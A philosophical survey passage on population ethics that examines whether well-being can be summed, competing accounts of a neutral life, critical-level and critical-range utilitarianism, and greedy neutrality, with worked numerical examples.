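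The most natural operation is to combine two groups of people into one, but it is unclear what we should then measure. If we measure how good the combined population is, independence rules out any concern for equality, because combining two populations with the same third group can create inequality in one and not in the other. Only someone who already accepts total utilitarianism's ranking of populations could use this method. If we measure how much well-being a population contains, we assume that such amounts exist, which is what we wanted to show. Nebel points out that we don't usually think a collection of beautiful objects contains a total amount of beauty.

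A third possibility is to measure how good the lives are for the people living them. In the running example, each of the two people at 5 is better off than each of the three at 4, so the two lives at 5 seem better for the people living them than the three lives at 4 do. But if lives at 4 have positive value, enough of them will have a larger sum than two lives at 5. So how good lives are for the people living them doesn't seem to grow with the number of people as a sum would.

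Nebel's last proposal starts with the most basic facts that make a life good or bad for a person, such as being happy today. A happy childhood followed by a sad adulthood may be worse than we would judge from each fact separately, because the life gets worse over time. The proposal counts this decline as a further basic fact. It then replaces all the facts with equally good or bad ones that do not interact, and adds their values to get the value of the original facts combined.

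This proposal accommodates many theories of well-being, but it makes a very strong assumption. For any number of people, it requires a set of non-interacting facts about a single person that matches everything good and bad in all those people's lives. Such a set may not exist if the most important goods consist in how the parts of a life fit together.

These proposals define zero differently. If we join parts of a life, zero is the value of a stretch that makes the life neither better nor worse, while if we measure the goodness of combined populations, zero is the critical level. A defender of a positive critical level would say that these are different levels, and the ranking of two people at 5 against three at 4 could depend on which one we used.

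In a 2024 paper, Nebel examines what would follow if well-being had a sum, without deciding whether it does. He proves that, if well-being satisfies the conditions for extensive measurement, total utilitarianism is the only rule that meets four further requirements. These are weak Pareto, anonymity for a fixed population, a limit on which information about well-being can affect a comparison, and the requirement that the social ranking itself satisfy the conditions for extensive measurement. The proof does not assume invariance, but it relies heavily on the fourth requirement. That requirement implies that the ranking of two outcomes stays the same when we combine each with the same third outcome, and critics of separability could object to this.

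Nebel thinks that if well-being has no sum, we have more reason to reject the invariance requirement, because keeping it would leave us with rules like averaging. He points out that if we kept the requirement but added a single fixed level because it is ethically important, we could add a second for the same reason. The two-norm theorem implies that the requirement would then exclude no rule. Blackorby and his co-authors welcome this freedom, while Nebel takes it to show that invariance has become trivial.

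### Where the special level comes from

Nebel's objection refutes the claim that the well-being scale must have a meaningful zero, but a special level is still needed. The ranking of two people at 5 and three at 4 still depends on whether θ is above or below the break-even level. Blackorby and his co-authors put the special level into the information about utility, whereas Nebel puts it into the ethical rule. Either way, anyone who compares populations of different sizes by adding up well-being has to know that level.

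Moving the level into the rule changes what we have to justify. If θ is a brute ethical fact, it doesn't have to be the level of a neutral life, and we can rank populations without knowing which lives are neutral. But we could not tell whether a life below θ is bad for the person living it, just as we could not with a scale whose zero is at the critical level.

A total utilitarian cannot leave this question open, because θ is the neutral level on that view. Nebel compares well-being with temperature. The freezing point of water is a real and important temperature, although nothing in the relations between temperatures singles it out. We find it by observing water. Similarly, the relations between levels of well-being might not single out a neutral level, but we could still identify one by describing a kind of life, as a norm does. A total utilitarian who rejects invariance therefore still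 needs an account of which lives are neutral.

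## What makes a life neutral

Parfit wrote in 1984 that a good life is "better than nothing" for the person living it, and a bad life is worse than nothing, so a neutral life would be as good as nothing. In *Better than nothing* (2023), Campbell Brown asks what "nothing" could refer to.

In everyday speech, it is usually clear what "better than nothing" compares. If a café has run out of ketchup and you say that vinegar is better than nothing, you are comparing chips with vinegar to plain chips. Someone dying in pain may likewise decide that living on would be worse than nothing, where "nothing" means the life they have already had, ending now. But a whole life has no earlier part to use as a baseline. Philosophers have proposed four replacements: never existing, an even balance of good and bad, a life with nothing good or bad in it, and a life that gets neither better nor worse as it goes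 on.

### What a zero has to do

A neutral level must meet three conditions to serve as the zero in population comparisons. One is that good lives are better than neutral ones, and neutral lives are better than bad ones. If some good life were worse than some bad life, no zero could lie below the good life and above the bad one.

The neutral level must also be the same for everyone. Suppose one population has two people at 5 and another has three people at 4. If the neutral level is 1 for everyone, the populations are worth 8 and 9. If it were 3 for the people in the second population, that population would be worth only 3. The same amount of well-being would then count for less merely because of who had it.

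Finally, the level must not be arbitrary. The freezing point of water meets the first two requirements as a zero for temperature, but it is the zero only by convention. Brown accepts that an account of neutrality could define a zero that is just as arbitrary. He finds it natural to associate neutrality with zero, because both suggest nothingness, but he doesn't try to settle the matter. Survey researchers face a similar problem, and the Happier Lives Institute remarks in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) that any particular neutral point between 0 and 5 on a 0-to-10 scale is arguably ad hoc.

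### Comparison with never existing

On the most literal reading of Parfit's phrase, a life is good if living it is better for the person than never existing, and neutral if the two are equally good. In 1999 Broome argued that such comparisons are never true. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, break his argument into steps, which we can apply to Cara:

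1. If living is better for Cara than never living, then never living is worse for her than living.
2. If never living is worse for her, it would also be worse for her if she never lived.
3. If Cara never lived, nothing could be better or worse for her, because there would be no Cara.
4. So living is not better for Cara than never living.

The same reasoning implies that even a life of agony isn't worse for someone than never existing. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, agrees with Broome because a person who doesn't exist has no level of wellbeing, not even zero. Blackorby and colleagues add that people who are pleased to have been born can't be claiming that existence is better for them than non-existence.

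If these philosophers are right, this account implies that no life is good, bad or neutral. Brown thinks the account confuses whether a life is good or bad with whether creating someone benefits or harms them. He imagines Annabelle, who has a wretched life and resents her parents for conceiving her. We can be sure that her life is bad and still doubt that her parents harmed her by creating her, since she could not have had a better life if she had never existed.

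Defenders of the comparison disagree about which step to reject. Melinda Roberts rejects step 3, holding that a person who doesn't exist has no properties and that having no properties amounts to having zero well-being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply in *The Value of Existence* (2015) that zero well-being is itself a property, so someone with no properties can't have it.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject step 2. They treat "better for" as a relation between two states and a person, which holds only if all three exist. The states are abstract, so they exist whether or not they come about. Since Cara is alive, we can say that her life is better for her than never existing. If she had never lived, she would not be there to stand in the relation, so it would not hold. It therefore doesn't follow that never existing would have been worse for her. *Glad to be alive* (2023) also defends such comparisons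 for people who exist.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object that this view makes the comparison depend oddly on what happens. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be awful. While they are deciding, it seems better for the child not to exist. Once they irrevocably decide against having the child, on this view it is no longer better for the child, because there will never be a child for it to be better for.

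They keep step 2 and weaken step 3. On their view, things can be better or worse for someone who never exists, as long as that person exists in one of the situations we are comparing. For example, if Admiral Nelson had survived Trafalgar, he might have had a son with Emma Hamilton, and we can say that it is worse for this son that he was never born. This requires thinking of a person as a set of descriptions across possible situations. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find that untenable, because a set of descriptions has no body and can't be happy or sad.

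Broome's argument is weaker than it first appears. Step 2 may seem obvious only because we are used to comparing outcomes in which the affected person exists either way. Greaves and Cusbert (2021) also argue in *Comparing existence and non-existence* that the metaphysical case against comparing the two proves too much, since it would imply that no world is better than any other for anybody.

Even if we can compare a life with never existing, we still have to identify which lives are exactly as good as never existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain "better for" by imagining a guardian angel who wants what is best for a person's sake. The angel prefers that the person exist if their welfare would be positive and not exist if it would be negative, so we must already know which lives have positive welfare to predict the angel's choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve similarly assume that some level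 of well-being is equivalent to never existing, without describing a life at that level.

If we asked people whether they are glad to exist, their answers might depend on more than their well-being. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe a man who has suffered greatly and achieved little but values his existence because he has treated others well and borne his troubles bravely. Another person might value an equally hard life because they believe it is part of God's plan. If such views determined the zero, it would be lower for members of some religious groups than for other people, and the account would fail the second test.

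### The balance of good and bad

Another proposal is that a life is good if it contains more good than bad, and neutral if the two are equal. Under Jeremy Bentham's hedonism, for example, we subtract the total pain in a life from the total pleasure. If pleasure and pain count equally, this is consistent with the ordering of lives from worse to better, and all neutral lives are at the same level.

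Some hedonists think that pain is worse than pleasure is good. Suppose the value of a life is its pleasure minus twice its pain. The table shows this value for each life, next to the classification we get by comparing its amounts of pleasure and pain. The first two lives are Brown's examples.

| Pleasure | Pain | Value of the life | Classification by amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 12 − 16 = −4 | Good |
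| 1 | 2 | 1 − 4 = −3 | Bad |
| 4 | 4 | 4 − 8 = −4 | Neutral |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neutral |

On this account, the first life counts as good and the second as bad, although the second is better. The last two lives both count as neutral, although one is better than the other by 4. The account therefore fails the first two tests.

We could instead compare how good the pleasure is with how bad the pain is, but Brown asks what this comparison means. If you enjoy an evening of drinking and have a hangover the next morning, was the evening more good than the hangover was bad? He compares this to asking whether an elephant is more large than a mouse is small. We might answer that the good outweighs the bad whenever a life containing just those amounts is good overall. But this would be circular, because the balance of good and bad was supposed to explain which lives are good overall.

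Comparing lives can show how much pleasure makes up for a given pain. If adding 2 units of pleasure and 1 of pain never makes a life better or worse, then a unit of pain counts twice as much as a unit of pleasure. The 12 units of pleasure in the first life then offset 6 of pain, so that life is as good as one with 2 units of pain and no pleasure. It is worse than a life with neither, but that makes it bad only if a life with neither is neutral or bad. Adding 10 to the value of every life would give the first two lives values of 6 and 7 without changing how pleasure trades off against pain. The balance account therefore needs a further claim about the value of a life with neither.

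Weighing the good in a life against the bad also assumes that we can sort its features into good and bad ones. Brown notes that this may fail if well-being depends on what it is rational to prefer. For example, a person may rationally want more solitude if they have absorbing work than if they don't. Solitude then has no fixed value, so we can't simply count it as good or bad.

### An empty life

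On the empty-life account, a life containing neither good nor bad is neutral, a life better than that is good, and a life worse than that is bad. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, sets zero at a life spent entirely in a coma, without any experiences. He assumes that such a life would be equally good or bad for everyone, which makes people's levels of well-being comparable. He doesn't assume that it is neutral, and says that lives may begin to count as good at a level other than his zero.

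Blackorby and his co-authors treat a life without experiences as neutral. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga use the same definition in *The structure of critical sets* and say that other accounts of neutrality would work equally well for their results.

This account compares one life with another, so it avoids the dispute about non-existence. By definition, it is also consistent with the ordering of lives. In the table, both of Brown's lives are worse than the life with no pleasure or pain, so both count as bad.

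An empty life can't serve as the standard for neutrality if life itself is good or bad. Thomas Nagel wrote that if we set aside everything in experience that makes life better or worse, what remains is positive. Andrew Lee's *The Neutrality of Life* argues against this view and others on which life itself is good. His example of an empty life contains only neutral experiences of grey. Lee also considers different views of how the value of life itself, if it has any, relates to the length of a life.

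Suppose life itself adds 1 unit of value a year, and the contents of an excellent life add another 100 a year. An excellent life of 73 years then has a total value of 7,373. An empty life of 7,374 years would be better, because its total value would be 7,374.

Alternatively, life itself might add a fixed amount, however long a person lives. Those who think life itself is good usually want to claim that a somewhat bad life can still be worth living. If the contents of such a life are worth −1 a year for 73 years, the fixed amount must be more than 73. But then a life consisting of one minute of agony, with a value of −73, would also be worth living. Lee calculates that the average moment of the short life would be about 38 million times as bad as the average moment of the long one. He argues that every version of the view has one of these two problems, and concludes that life itself is neutral.

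Lee finds it implausible that life itself is bad. But Brown points out that some hedonists might think a life without pleasure is bad, even if it is free of pain. They could count missing pleasure as something bad, so that a life in a coma would no longer be empty, but they would have to say how much pleasure it is missing.

The length of the coma matters too. Suppose, as in Brown's example of a critical level within a life, that a life is worth its pleasure minus its pain, minus 1 for every year lived. This would allow a short, very happy life to be better than any number of years of faint pleasure. It would also give a 40-year coma a value of −40 and an 80-year coma −80. Neither life contains pleasure or pain, but they can't both define the zero level. A coma defines a single zero level only if making the coma longer is neither good nor bad for the person.

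### A life that gets neither better nor worse

The temporal account starts with the question of whether it would be good for a life to continue. In *A Life Worth Living* (2004), a chapter of his book *Weighing Lives*, Broome defines the neutral level for extending life as the level of well-being at which living on is exactly as good for the person as dying. Bykvist extends this to whole lives by calling a life constantly neutral if it is at this level at all times. Any other life is good if it is better than a constantly neutral life, neutral if it is equally good, and bad if it is worse.

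Broome suggests that a constantly neutral life may be as bad as a life in a coma, and that it would very plausibly be better if such a life never started. Bykvist replies that the life can't be bad for the person, since dying sooner would then be better for them and the life wouldn't be neutral. If it is bad in some other way, perhaps because it is meaningless, its level of well-being doesn't show this. Someone could spend their whole life on worthwhile projects, with the pleasure of success exactly balancing the displeasure of effort, and their well-being would be zero at every moment, just as in the coma. Broome's example therefore doesn't give someone who cares only about well-being a reason to place the critical level above the neutral level.

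In his review of *Weighing Lives*, Cullity doubts that we can always derive a life's value from the person's well-being at each moment. Nelson Mandela was badly off on Robben Island, but overcoming that hardship may have made his life as a whole better for him. Brown avoids this difficulty with a version of the temporal account based on how good the whole life would have been if it had ended at each earlier time.

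Suppose we graph these values for a person who suffers until the age of ten. Their life would have been worth −50 if it had ended then, and its value rises steadily afterwards to −10 at death. From the age of ten, it was always good for this person to go on living. But if the graph starts at 0, the value fell from 0 to −10 over the whole life, so the life is bad.

There is no shortest possible life, so the starting value has to be the value the life approaches as we imagine it ending earlier and earlier. Brown reports that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson suggested a definition like this, after first proposing a temporal account in 1997. This definition implies that a life is good if it keeps getting better as a whole the longer it lasts, and bad if it keeps getting worse. A life of uninterrupted pain is bad even if the pain slowly fades, because every extra day still adds pain. Under the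 theory that subtracts 1 for every year, both comas are also bad, since they get worse the longer they last.

This account's neutral level separates lives that have become better by continuing from lives that have become worse, so it isn't arbitrary in the way the freezing point of water is. It may still be the wrong level for deciding whether to create someone. Cullity notes that "barely worth living" can mean either that a life is only just worth continuing or that adding it to the world is only just an improvement. Broome thinks these are different levels.

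### Brown's impossibility theorem

The temporal account can also conflict with the ordering of lives. Suppose one life starts at 0 and rises to 1, while another is at 2 throughout. On this account, the first is good because it improves and the second is neutral because it doesn't change, even though the second is better.

We could use the unchanging life as the standard, as in Bykvist's definition, and call the first life bad because it is worse. But if there is another unchanging life at 3, we need a reason to choose one of the two unchanging lives as the standard.

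Brown proves that no temporal account can avoid such problems if it must work for every possible pattern of lives and values (an unrestricted domain). He assumes that we start with a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, and he sets three requirements. First, exactly one number must be able to serve as the zero, with good lives above it, bad lives below it and neutral lives exactly at it. Second, changing the scale must not change which lives are good, neutral or bad. Third, the classification must depend only on how good each life is and which lives are shortened versions of others, since otherwise we could choose any life and call it neutral.

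Now imagine a life for every whole number, positive, negative and zero, that stays at that number however long it lasts.

1. Add 1 to the value of every life. This changes only the scale, so the life that was at 4 and is now at 5 keeps its classification.
2. On the new scale, that life has the same value, the same flat graph and the same pattern of lives around it as the life at 5 had on the old scale. It must therefore also have the classification that the life at 5 had.
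3. So the lives originally at 4 and 5 have the same classification. The same argument applies to every neighbouring pair, so all the lives have the same classification.
4. They can't all be neutral, because some are better than others. If they were all good, the zero would have to be below every whole number, and if they were all bad, it would have to be above every whole number. No such number exists.

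The earlier proof that a common scale without a fixed zero rules out a fixed critical level also relied on adding 1 to every utility level. The temporal account was supposed to identify a zero from how lives change over time, but the lives in Brown's example don't change.

### Lives that start from the same value

Brown proposes to rule out such cases by requiring that all lives approach the same value as they get shorter, which he calls convergence. This is plausible because lives of 80 seconds can't differ in value nearly as much as lives of 80 years. If all lives start from the same value, we can use that value as the zero. A life that only improves must then end above zero, and a life that only gets worse must end below it.

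Convergence alone does not quite determine a unique zero. Suppose every possible life starts at 0 and improves, with final values of …, ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4, … and no highest or lowest. Doubling all the values moves each life to the place of the next one up, so all the lives must have the same classification. If we call them all good, as seems natural, any negative number could serve as the zero just as well as 0. Brown suggests that we could choose 0 because it is the highest number that works. Alternatively, we could require at least one possible life that never gets better or worse. Together with convergence, this leaves exactly one zero, and it no longer matters whether we compare a life with its own starting value or with an unchanging life.

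These restrictions exclude some theories of well-being. Average hedonism, on which a life's value is its average pleasure per unit of time, violates convergence. Suppose one person has 8 units of pleasure every hour and another has 3. Their averages are 8 and 3 however short their lives are. On the temporal account, both lives would be neutral because neither average changes with the length of the life, even though one life is better and both seem good. Brown thinks average hedonism is implausible anyway, because it implies that someone whose life is very happy, but slightly less so in the second half, would have been better off dying halfway through.

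Convergence also excludes theories on which some fact about a whole life makes it better or worse however short it is. For example, someone might strongly prefer not to have been conceived through sexual assault, even if they would never find out. Shortening the life doesn't change how it began, so this preference need not weaken as we imagine earlier and earlier deaths. Brown considers the reply that how someone was conceived is not part of how their life goes for them, but he doesn't think a reply of this kind will work in every case.

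John Stuart Mill's claim that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig raises a similar difficulty. If every human life were better than every pig's life, some human lives that only got worse would be better than pigs' lives that never got worse. Convergence rules this out. But Mill may have meant only that humans are capable of higher pleasures. This weaker claim is compatible with convergence, since very short lives contain little pleasure of any kind.

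The temporal account seems the most promising of the four, because it applies to many theories of well-being and does not require comparisons with non-existence. It also gives the same result as the empty-life account whenever prolonging an empty life is neither good nor bad. But Brown acknowledges that some theories of well-being may fit none of the four accounts. Supporters of those theories would have to define neutrality another way, treat it as a basic idea without a definition, or give up rules such as total utilitarianism that require a fixed zero.

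Even with the temporal account, whether a particular life is good, bad or neutral depends on which theory of well-being is correct. Suppose Cara would live for 80 years and have 60 more units of pleasure than of pain, and creating her would affect nobody else. If her well-being is her pleasure minus her pain, her life is worth 60, so creating her is better than not creating her according to total utilitarianism. If each year of life also counts as −1, her life is worth −20, so creating her is worse.

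## Ranges of neutral levels

All four accounts of neutrality are attempts to identify a single level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. But many people think that adding any of a wide range of lives can leave the world neither better nor worse. If they are right, comparing populations of different sizes might not require an exact zero.

### The intuition of neutrality

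We tend not to count a new person's well-being for or against creating them. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The intuition applies between two extremes, because adding someone whose life is full of suffering seems bad, and some people think that adding someone with a wonderful life is good.

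The intuition affects practical decisions. When economists value road safety, they count the benefit to the people it saves, but not the well-being of their future descendants. A shortage of resources doesn't explain the omission, because people who are already alive use resources too, and we still want to keep them alive.

"Neutral" can't mean "equally good" here, because under Strong Pareto each outcome has at most one critical level. Adding Cara at 3 and adding her at 1 therefore can't both leave the world exactly as good as before.

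Broome therefore considers a weaker interpretation, on which the outcomes with and without the new person are incommensurable, or unranked, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. This avoids the problem, because two outcomes can both be unranked against a third even though one is better than the other.

### Critical bands and critical ranges

In *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) respond to Broome's earlier objection that any fixed critical level is either too low or too high. They replace the single critical level with an interval of levels, Q.

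Two versions of the theory differ in one symbol. Both rank populations of the same size by total utility. For populations of different sizes, with utilities uᵢ in the first and vᵢ in the second, the conditions are:

- *Critical-band utilitarianism*: the first outcome is at least as good as the second exactly when Σ(uᵢ − c) ≥ Σ(vᵢ − c) for every c in Q.
- *Critical-range utilitarianism*: the first outcome is better than the second exactly when Σ(uᵢ − c) > Σ(vᵢ − c) for every c in Q.

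If neither outcome meets the condition against the other, they are unranked. Populations of different sizes are never equally good, because the two sums are equal for at most one value of c and Q contains more than one value.

The table applies both theories to a population of two people at 5 and a population of three people at 4. It gives each population's value at the bottom and the top of the range.

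| Range | Two people at 5 | Three people at 4 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 and 8 | 12 and 9 | Three people |
| 1 to 3 | 8 and 4 | 9 and 3 | Unranked |
| 3 to 4 | 4 and 2 | 3 and 0 | Two people |

The break-even neutral level for these two populations is 2. If the whole range of neutral levels is below 2, the larger population is better. If the whole range is above 2, the smaller population is better. If 2 is inside the range, the populations are unranked.

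The theories can disagree if the break-even level is at one end of the range. Suppose Q runs from 2 to 3, inclusive. At 2 the populations tie at 6 each, and at every other level the smaller population, with two people, is ahead. Critical-band utilitarianism ranks the smaller population as better because it requires only that this population never fall behind. Critical-range utilitarianism leaves the populations unranked because it requires the smaller one to be strictly ahead at every level.

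Many philosophers have treated critical-range and critical-band utilitarianism as identical. Bossert and colleagues prove that the two theories coincide only if Q excludes both its endpoints. They define the critical set as the levels at which adding a person leaves the outcomes unranked. This set is Q in critical-range utilitarianism and Q without its endpoints in critical-band utilitarianism. For example, if a band's upper endpoint is 3, adding someone at 3 is an improvement, even though 3 belongs to the band. Bossert and colleagues prefer critical sets without endpoints because, if adding someone at one level is neither good nor bad, they think the same should be true at levels very close to it.

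The critical set must be an interval. Suppose that adding a person at 1 is unranked against adding nobody, and so is adding a person at 3. If adding someone at 2 were at least as good as adding nobody, adding someone at 3 would be too. If adding nobody were at least as good as adding someone at 2, it would also be at least as good as adding someone at 1. Both contradict the assumption, so adding someone at 2 is unranked as well. If we also assume that adding a wonderful enough life is good and adding a miserable enough one is bad, the interval has an upper and a lower end.

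### The information a range requires

Leaving some additions unranked looked like a way out of the impossibility theorem for a common scale without a fixed zero. But on such a scale we can't leave only some of them unranked:

1. Suppose that adding a person at 5 to some outcome is unranked against adding nobody. By separability across populations, the same is true for every outcome.
2. Change every utility u to a + b·u. By information invariance, adding a person at a + 5b is also unranked.
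3. Even if b is 1, a + 5 can be any number. Adding a person is therefore unranked at every level.

The range must then be the whole line. Let the totals of two populations be U and V, and their sizes n and m. At the critical level c, the difference in value between them is

(U − V) − (n − m)·c.

If n and m differ, this is positive for some values of c and negative for others. So if the range includes every number, critical-range utilitarianism never ranks populations of different sizes. It escapes the impossibility theorem because it satisfies separability and has no critical level at which adding a person leaves a population equally good. But it also implies that eleven people at 100 are no better than ten people at −100. A natural unit of well-being would not help, because step 3 keeps b at 1.

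A ratio scale with neutral lives at zero allows more ranges, because the range has to stay the same only when we multiply every utility by a positive number. If the range contains 1, it must contain every positive number, and if it contains −1, it must contain every negative number.

| Range on a ratio scale | Adding a good life | Adding a bad life | Different sizes in general |
|---|---|---|---|
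| Zero only | Better | Worse | Total utilitarianism |
| Zero upward | Unranked | Worse | A larger population is never better |
| Zero downward | Better | Unranked | A smaller population is never better |
| The whole line | Unranked | Unranked | No ranking |

The range from zero upward comes closest to Narveson's slogan, and Broome mentions that the neutral range may extend upwards to infinity. A larger population would then be better only if its total exceeded the smaller one's by more than (n − m)·c for every c in the range, however large, which no finite total can do. But the smaller population is better whenever its total is higher.

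Suppose Ana could exist alone with a utility of −100, or she and Ben could both exist with a utility of 100. At a critical level of 400, the first outcome is worth −500 and the second −600, so the second isn't better. Turning Ana's terrible life into a wonderful one should be a great improvement, but adding Ben, whose life is also wonderful, makes the outcomes unranked.

If zero is an endpoint of the range, critical-range utilitarianism leaves the outcomes with and without an added life at zero unranked when the range includes zero. Adding that life makes the outcome worse if the range excludes zero, or under critical-band utilitarianism.

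If we want a range of neutral levels, but also think that adding a wonderful enough life makes the world better and adding a miserable enough one makes it worse, the range must have an upper and a lower end. At least one end is not zero, so it represents a different quality of life when we change the unit. Suppose the range runs from 1 to 3. Two people at 5 and three people at 4 are then unranked, because their break-even level of 2 is inside the range. Doubling every utility gives two people at 10 and three at 8, and raises the break-even level to 4. This is above the range, so the larger population is now better, although nobody's life has changed. A bounded range therefore requires a fixed unit as well as a fixed zero. The two norms that assign zero to a neutral life and one to an excellent life would provide both.

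### Greedy neutrality

Unranked additions can also cancel out gains and losses to other people. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) gives an example in which Adam is at 3 and Eve is at 4. In a second outcome, Adam stays at 3, Eve falls to 3, and Cain is added at 3. The totals are 7 and 9, so the outcomes are equally good if the neutral level is 2. If neutral levels range from 1 to 3, the outcomes are unranked despite Eve's loss.

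The change makes Eve worse off and adds a person at a neutral level. A bad thing and a neutral thing together should be bad, but here the result is neither better nor worse. Broome calls this neutrality greedy because it stops the harm to Eve from making the outcome worse. Adding more people can do the same for much larger harms. Suppose Adam starts at 30 and Eve at 40, and in the second outcome they and a hundred new people are all at 3. The totals are 70 and 306, which gives a break-even level of 236/100 = 2.36, so these outcomes are unranked too.

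Broome applies this to global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people are born, since those who die early have fewer descendants and mass migration affects birth rates. If neutrality is greedy, these changes in population will probably make global warming neither good nor bad overall, despite the harm of the deaths. He finds this absurd, so he gives up the intuition, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better.

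Rabinowicz replies that the objection confuses two meanings of "neutral". If adding Cain left the value of the world exactly the same, it couldn't offset Eve's loss. But on the range view, adding him only makes the world neither better nor worse, which doesn't rule out offsetting a loss. He also notes that Broome's own theory, on which there is a single neutral level whose location is vague, has similar results. In the larger example, the first population is worth 68 and the second 204 if the level is 1, but they are worth 64 and 0 if it is 3, so it is indeterminate which is better.

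This reply shows the range view is consistent but gives up much of what made the intuition useful. We wanted to evaluate road safety or climate policy without considering population size. With a greedy range, we have to work out how many people a policy adds and how well off they are, because their existence may offset the policy's other effects.

The usual examples of incommensurability involve a conflict between different values, as when Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between caring for his mother and fighting for France. Adding a person doesn't seem to involve such a conflict, so incommensurability here needs another explanation. Rabinowicz answers that one outcome is better than another if we are required to prefer it. If we may prefer either, the two are on a par, which is one way of being unranked. One person might welcome new lives with utility above 1 and another only those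 above 3, and both preferences could be reasonable. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, argues by contrast that a difference in the number of people alone is not enough for incommensurability, even within some range.

### When the neutral level is itself a range

On the usual version of the theory, a life in the range can be good for the person living it even though adding it doesn't make the world better. Rabinowicz (2022), in *Getting Personal*, explores a version in which a life in the range is neither better nor worse for the person than never existing, and a life above the range is good both for the person and for the world. This version requires the comparisons with non-existence that Broome rejects.

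A range of neutral levels also leaves no life exactly neutral. Suppose we can rank all lives from worse to better, and a life at 2 is exactly as good for Cara as never existing. A life at 3 would then be better for her than never existing, so it would be good and couldn't belong to the range. *Personalized Neutral-Range Utilitarianism with Incommensurable Lives* (Rabinowicz 2022) reaches the same conclusion in a more general framework, where some lives are unranked against each other.

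Suppose lives below 0 are bad, lives above 4 are good, and the levels from 0 to 4 are neutral. Enough lives at 4.1 are still better than ten lives at 100. At a critical level of 4, 10,000 lives at 4.1 have a total value of 1,000, while the ten lives at 100 have a total value of 960, and the gap is larger at every lower critical level. But a life at 4.1 is now much better than any bad life, which makes this version of the repugnant conclusion easier to accept.

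It is harder to accept that the ten excellent lives are not better than 20,000 lives at 0.1, which are not good and are very close to being bad. At a critical level of 0, the 20,000 lives are worth 2,000 and the ten only 1,000, so the theory can't rank the ten higher. It doesn't rank the 20,000 higher either, but Rabinowicz acknowledges that the result is worrying.

The norm that gives a neutral life the number zero does not work on this view. If lives at 1 and 3 are both neutral, a scale that records which is better can't put both at zero. We would instead have to identify the lives at the top and bottom of the neutral range.

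### Sharp boundaries and nearly empty lives

Thornley argues in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* (2022) that these boundaries create problems of their own. Suppose again that the range runs from 0 to 4. Then no number of people at 3.99 is better than one person at 4.01, even though the two kinds of life could differ by only a moment of mild pain. This is because, at a critical level of 4, the life at 4.01 has positive value and each life at 3.99 has negative value.

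Thornley illustrates the problem with very simple lives. Each contains a minute of dreamless sleep and either some happiness, some suffering or neither, but never both. If the amounts vary in small enough steps, a range of neutral levels that includes the life with neither must also include some life with a little happiness and nothing bad, or one with a little suffering and nothing good.

This makes greedy neutrality look worse. Suppose a life with neither happiness nor suffering is at 0, and a life at 1 contains a little happiness and nothing bad. One population has ten people at 100 and 700 people at 1, and a second has ten people at −100. At a critical level of 4, the first is worth 960 − 2,100 = −1,140 and the second −1,040. So the first isn't better, even if it contains only happiness and the second only suffering. Moving the range doesn't solve the problem, since it will always include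 some lives with only happiness or some with only suffering.

A range also fails to explain why some outcomes with the same number of people seem unranked. Thornley compares a turbulent life of great joys and miseries with a drab life of potatoes and background music. Perhaps neither is better, but they don't seem equally good, because adding ketchup to the drab life would improve it without making it better than the turbulent one. The critical level cancels out when two populations are the same size, so a range of critical levels can't leave these outcomes unranked.

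### Position and width

A bounded range combines two pieces of information, a critical level and a margin. For example, a range from 1 to 3 gives almost the same ranking as a single critical level of 2 with a margin of 1 for each person by which the populations differ in size. At that level, two people at 5 are worth 6 and three people at 4.5 are worth 7.5. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the margin of 1, so the larger population is better. Three people at 4 are worth 6, the same as two people at 5, so those two populations are unranked.

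In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga study a more general class of rankings in which the required margin depends on the difference in population size. A margin is an amount of utility, so its numerical value has to change when we change the unit of utility. The position of the range must also change if we move the zero of the utility scale.

Using a range increases the number of levels we have to identify. A critical-level utilitarian can put zero at the critical level and needs no other fixed point. If we put zero at the bottom of a bounded range, we still have to say which lives are at the top. Nebel proposes building a single critical level into the ethical rule, but if we did the same with a range, the rule would still need two special levels.

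A range does reduce the precision we need in some cases. If the break-even level is 2, moving the bottom of the range from 1 to 1.5 doesn't change the comparison. Rabinowicz also allows the boundaries to be vague. But a range differs from uncertainty about a single level. If there were a single neutral level somewhere between 1 and 3, we might learn from better evidence that three people at 4 are better than two people at 5. If every level between 1 and 3 belongs to the critical range, no further evidence about people's lives could establish that.

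Thornley suggests that imprecision can also arise within a life, because there is often no exact rate at which happiness makes up for suffering. Suppose a unit of pain may count for anything between one and two units of pleasure. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is then worth 4 at one end and −4 at the other, so it is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. A life with no pleasure or pain is worth 0 at every rate. If we rank one population above another only when its total is higher at every rate, changing the unit makes no difference, so this kind of imprecision doesn't require a second fixed level. It still requires the first one, because a total utilitarian can use these totals to rank populations of different sizes only if a life without pleasure or pain is neutral.

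## Estimating the neutral level

To apply total utilitarianism to real populations, we have to find the neutral level on a scale we can measure, such as consumption or life satisfaction. Economists commonly assume that someone who consumes c dollars a year has a utility of ln c, the natural logarithm of c, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Adding a constant to this function doesn't affect how much people should save, how much insurance they should buy or how a fixed group should divide its income, so economists usually ignore it. But the constant does change the neutral level, and therefore how many people there should be.

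### The best population for a fixed total

Suppose n people share a total of C dollars a year equally, so each consumes c = C/n. Let c₀ be the consumption of a neutral life, and let each person's utility be ln(c/c₀), or ln c − ln c₀. If everyone lives equally long, a total utilitarian would choose n to maximize n·ln(c/c₀).

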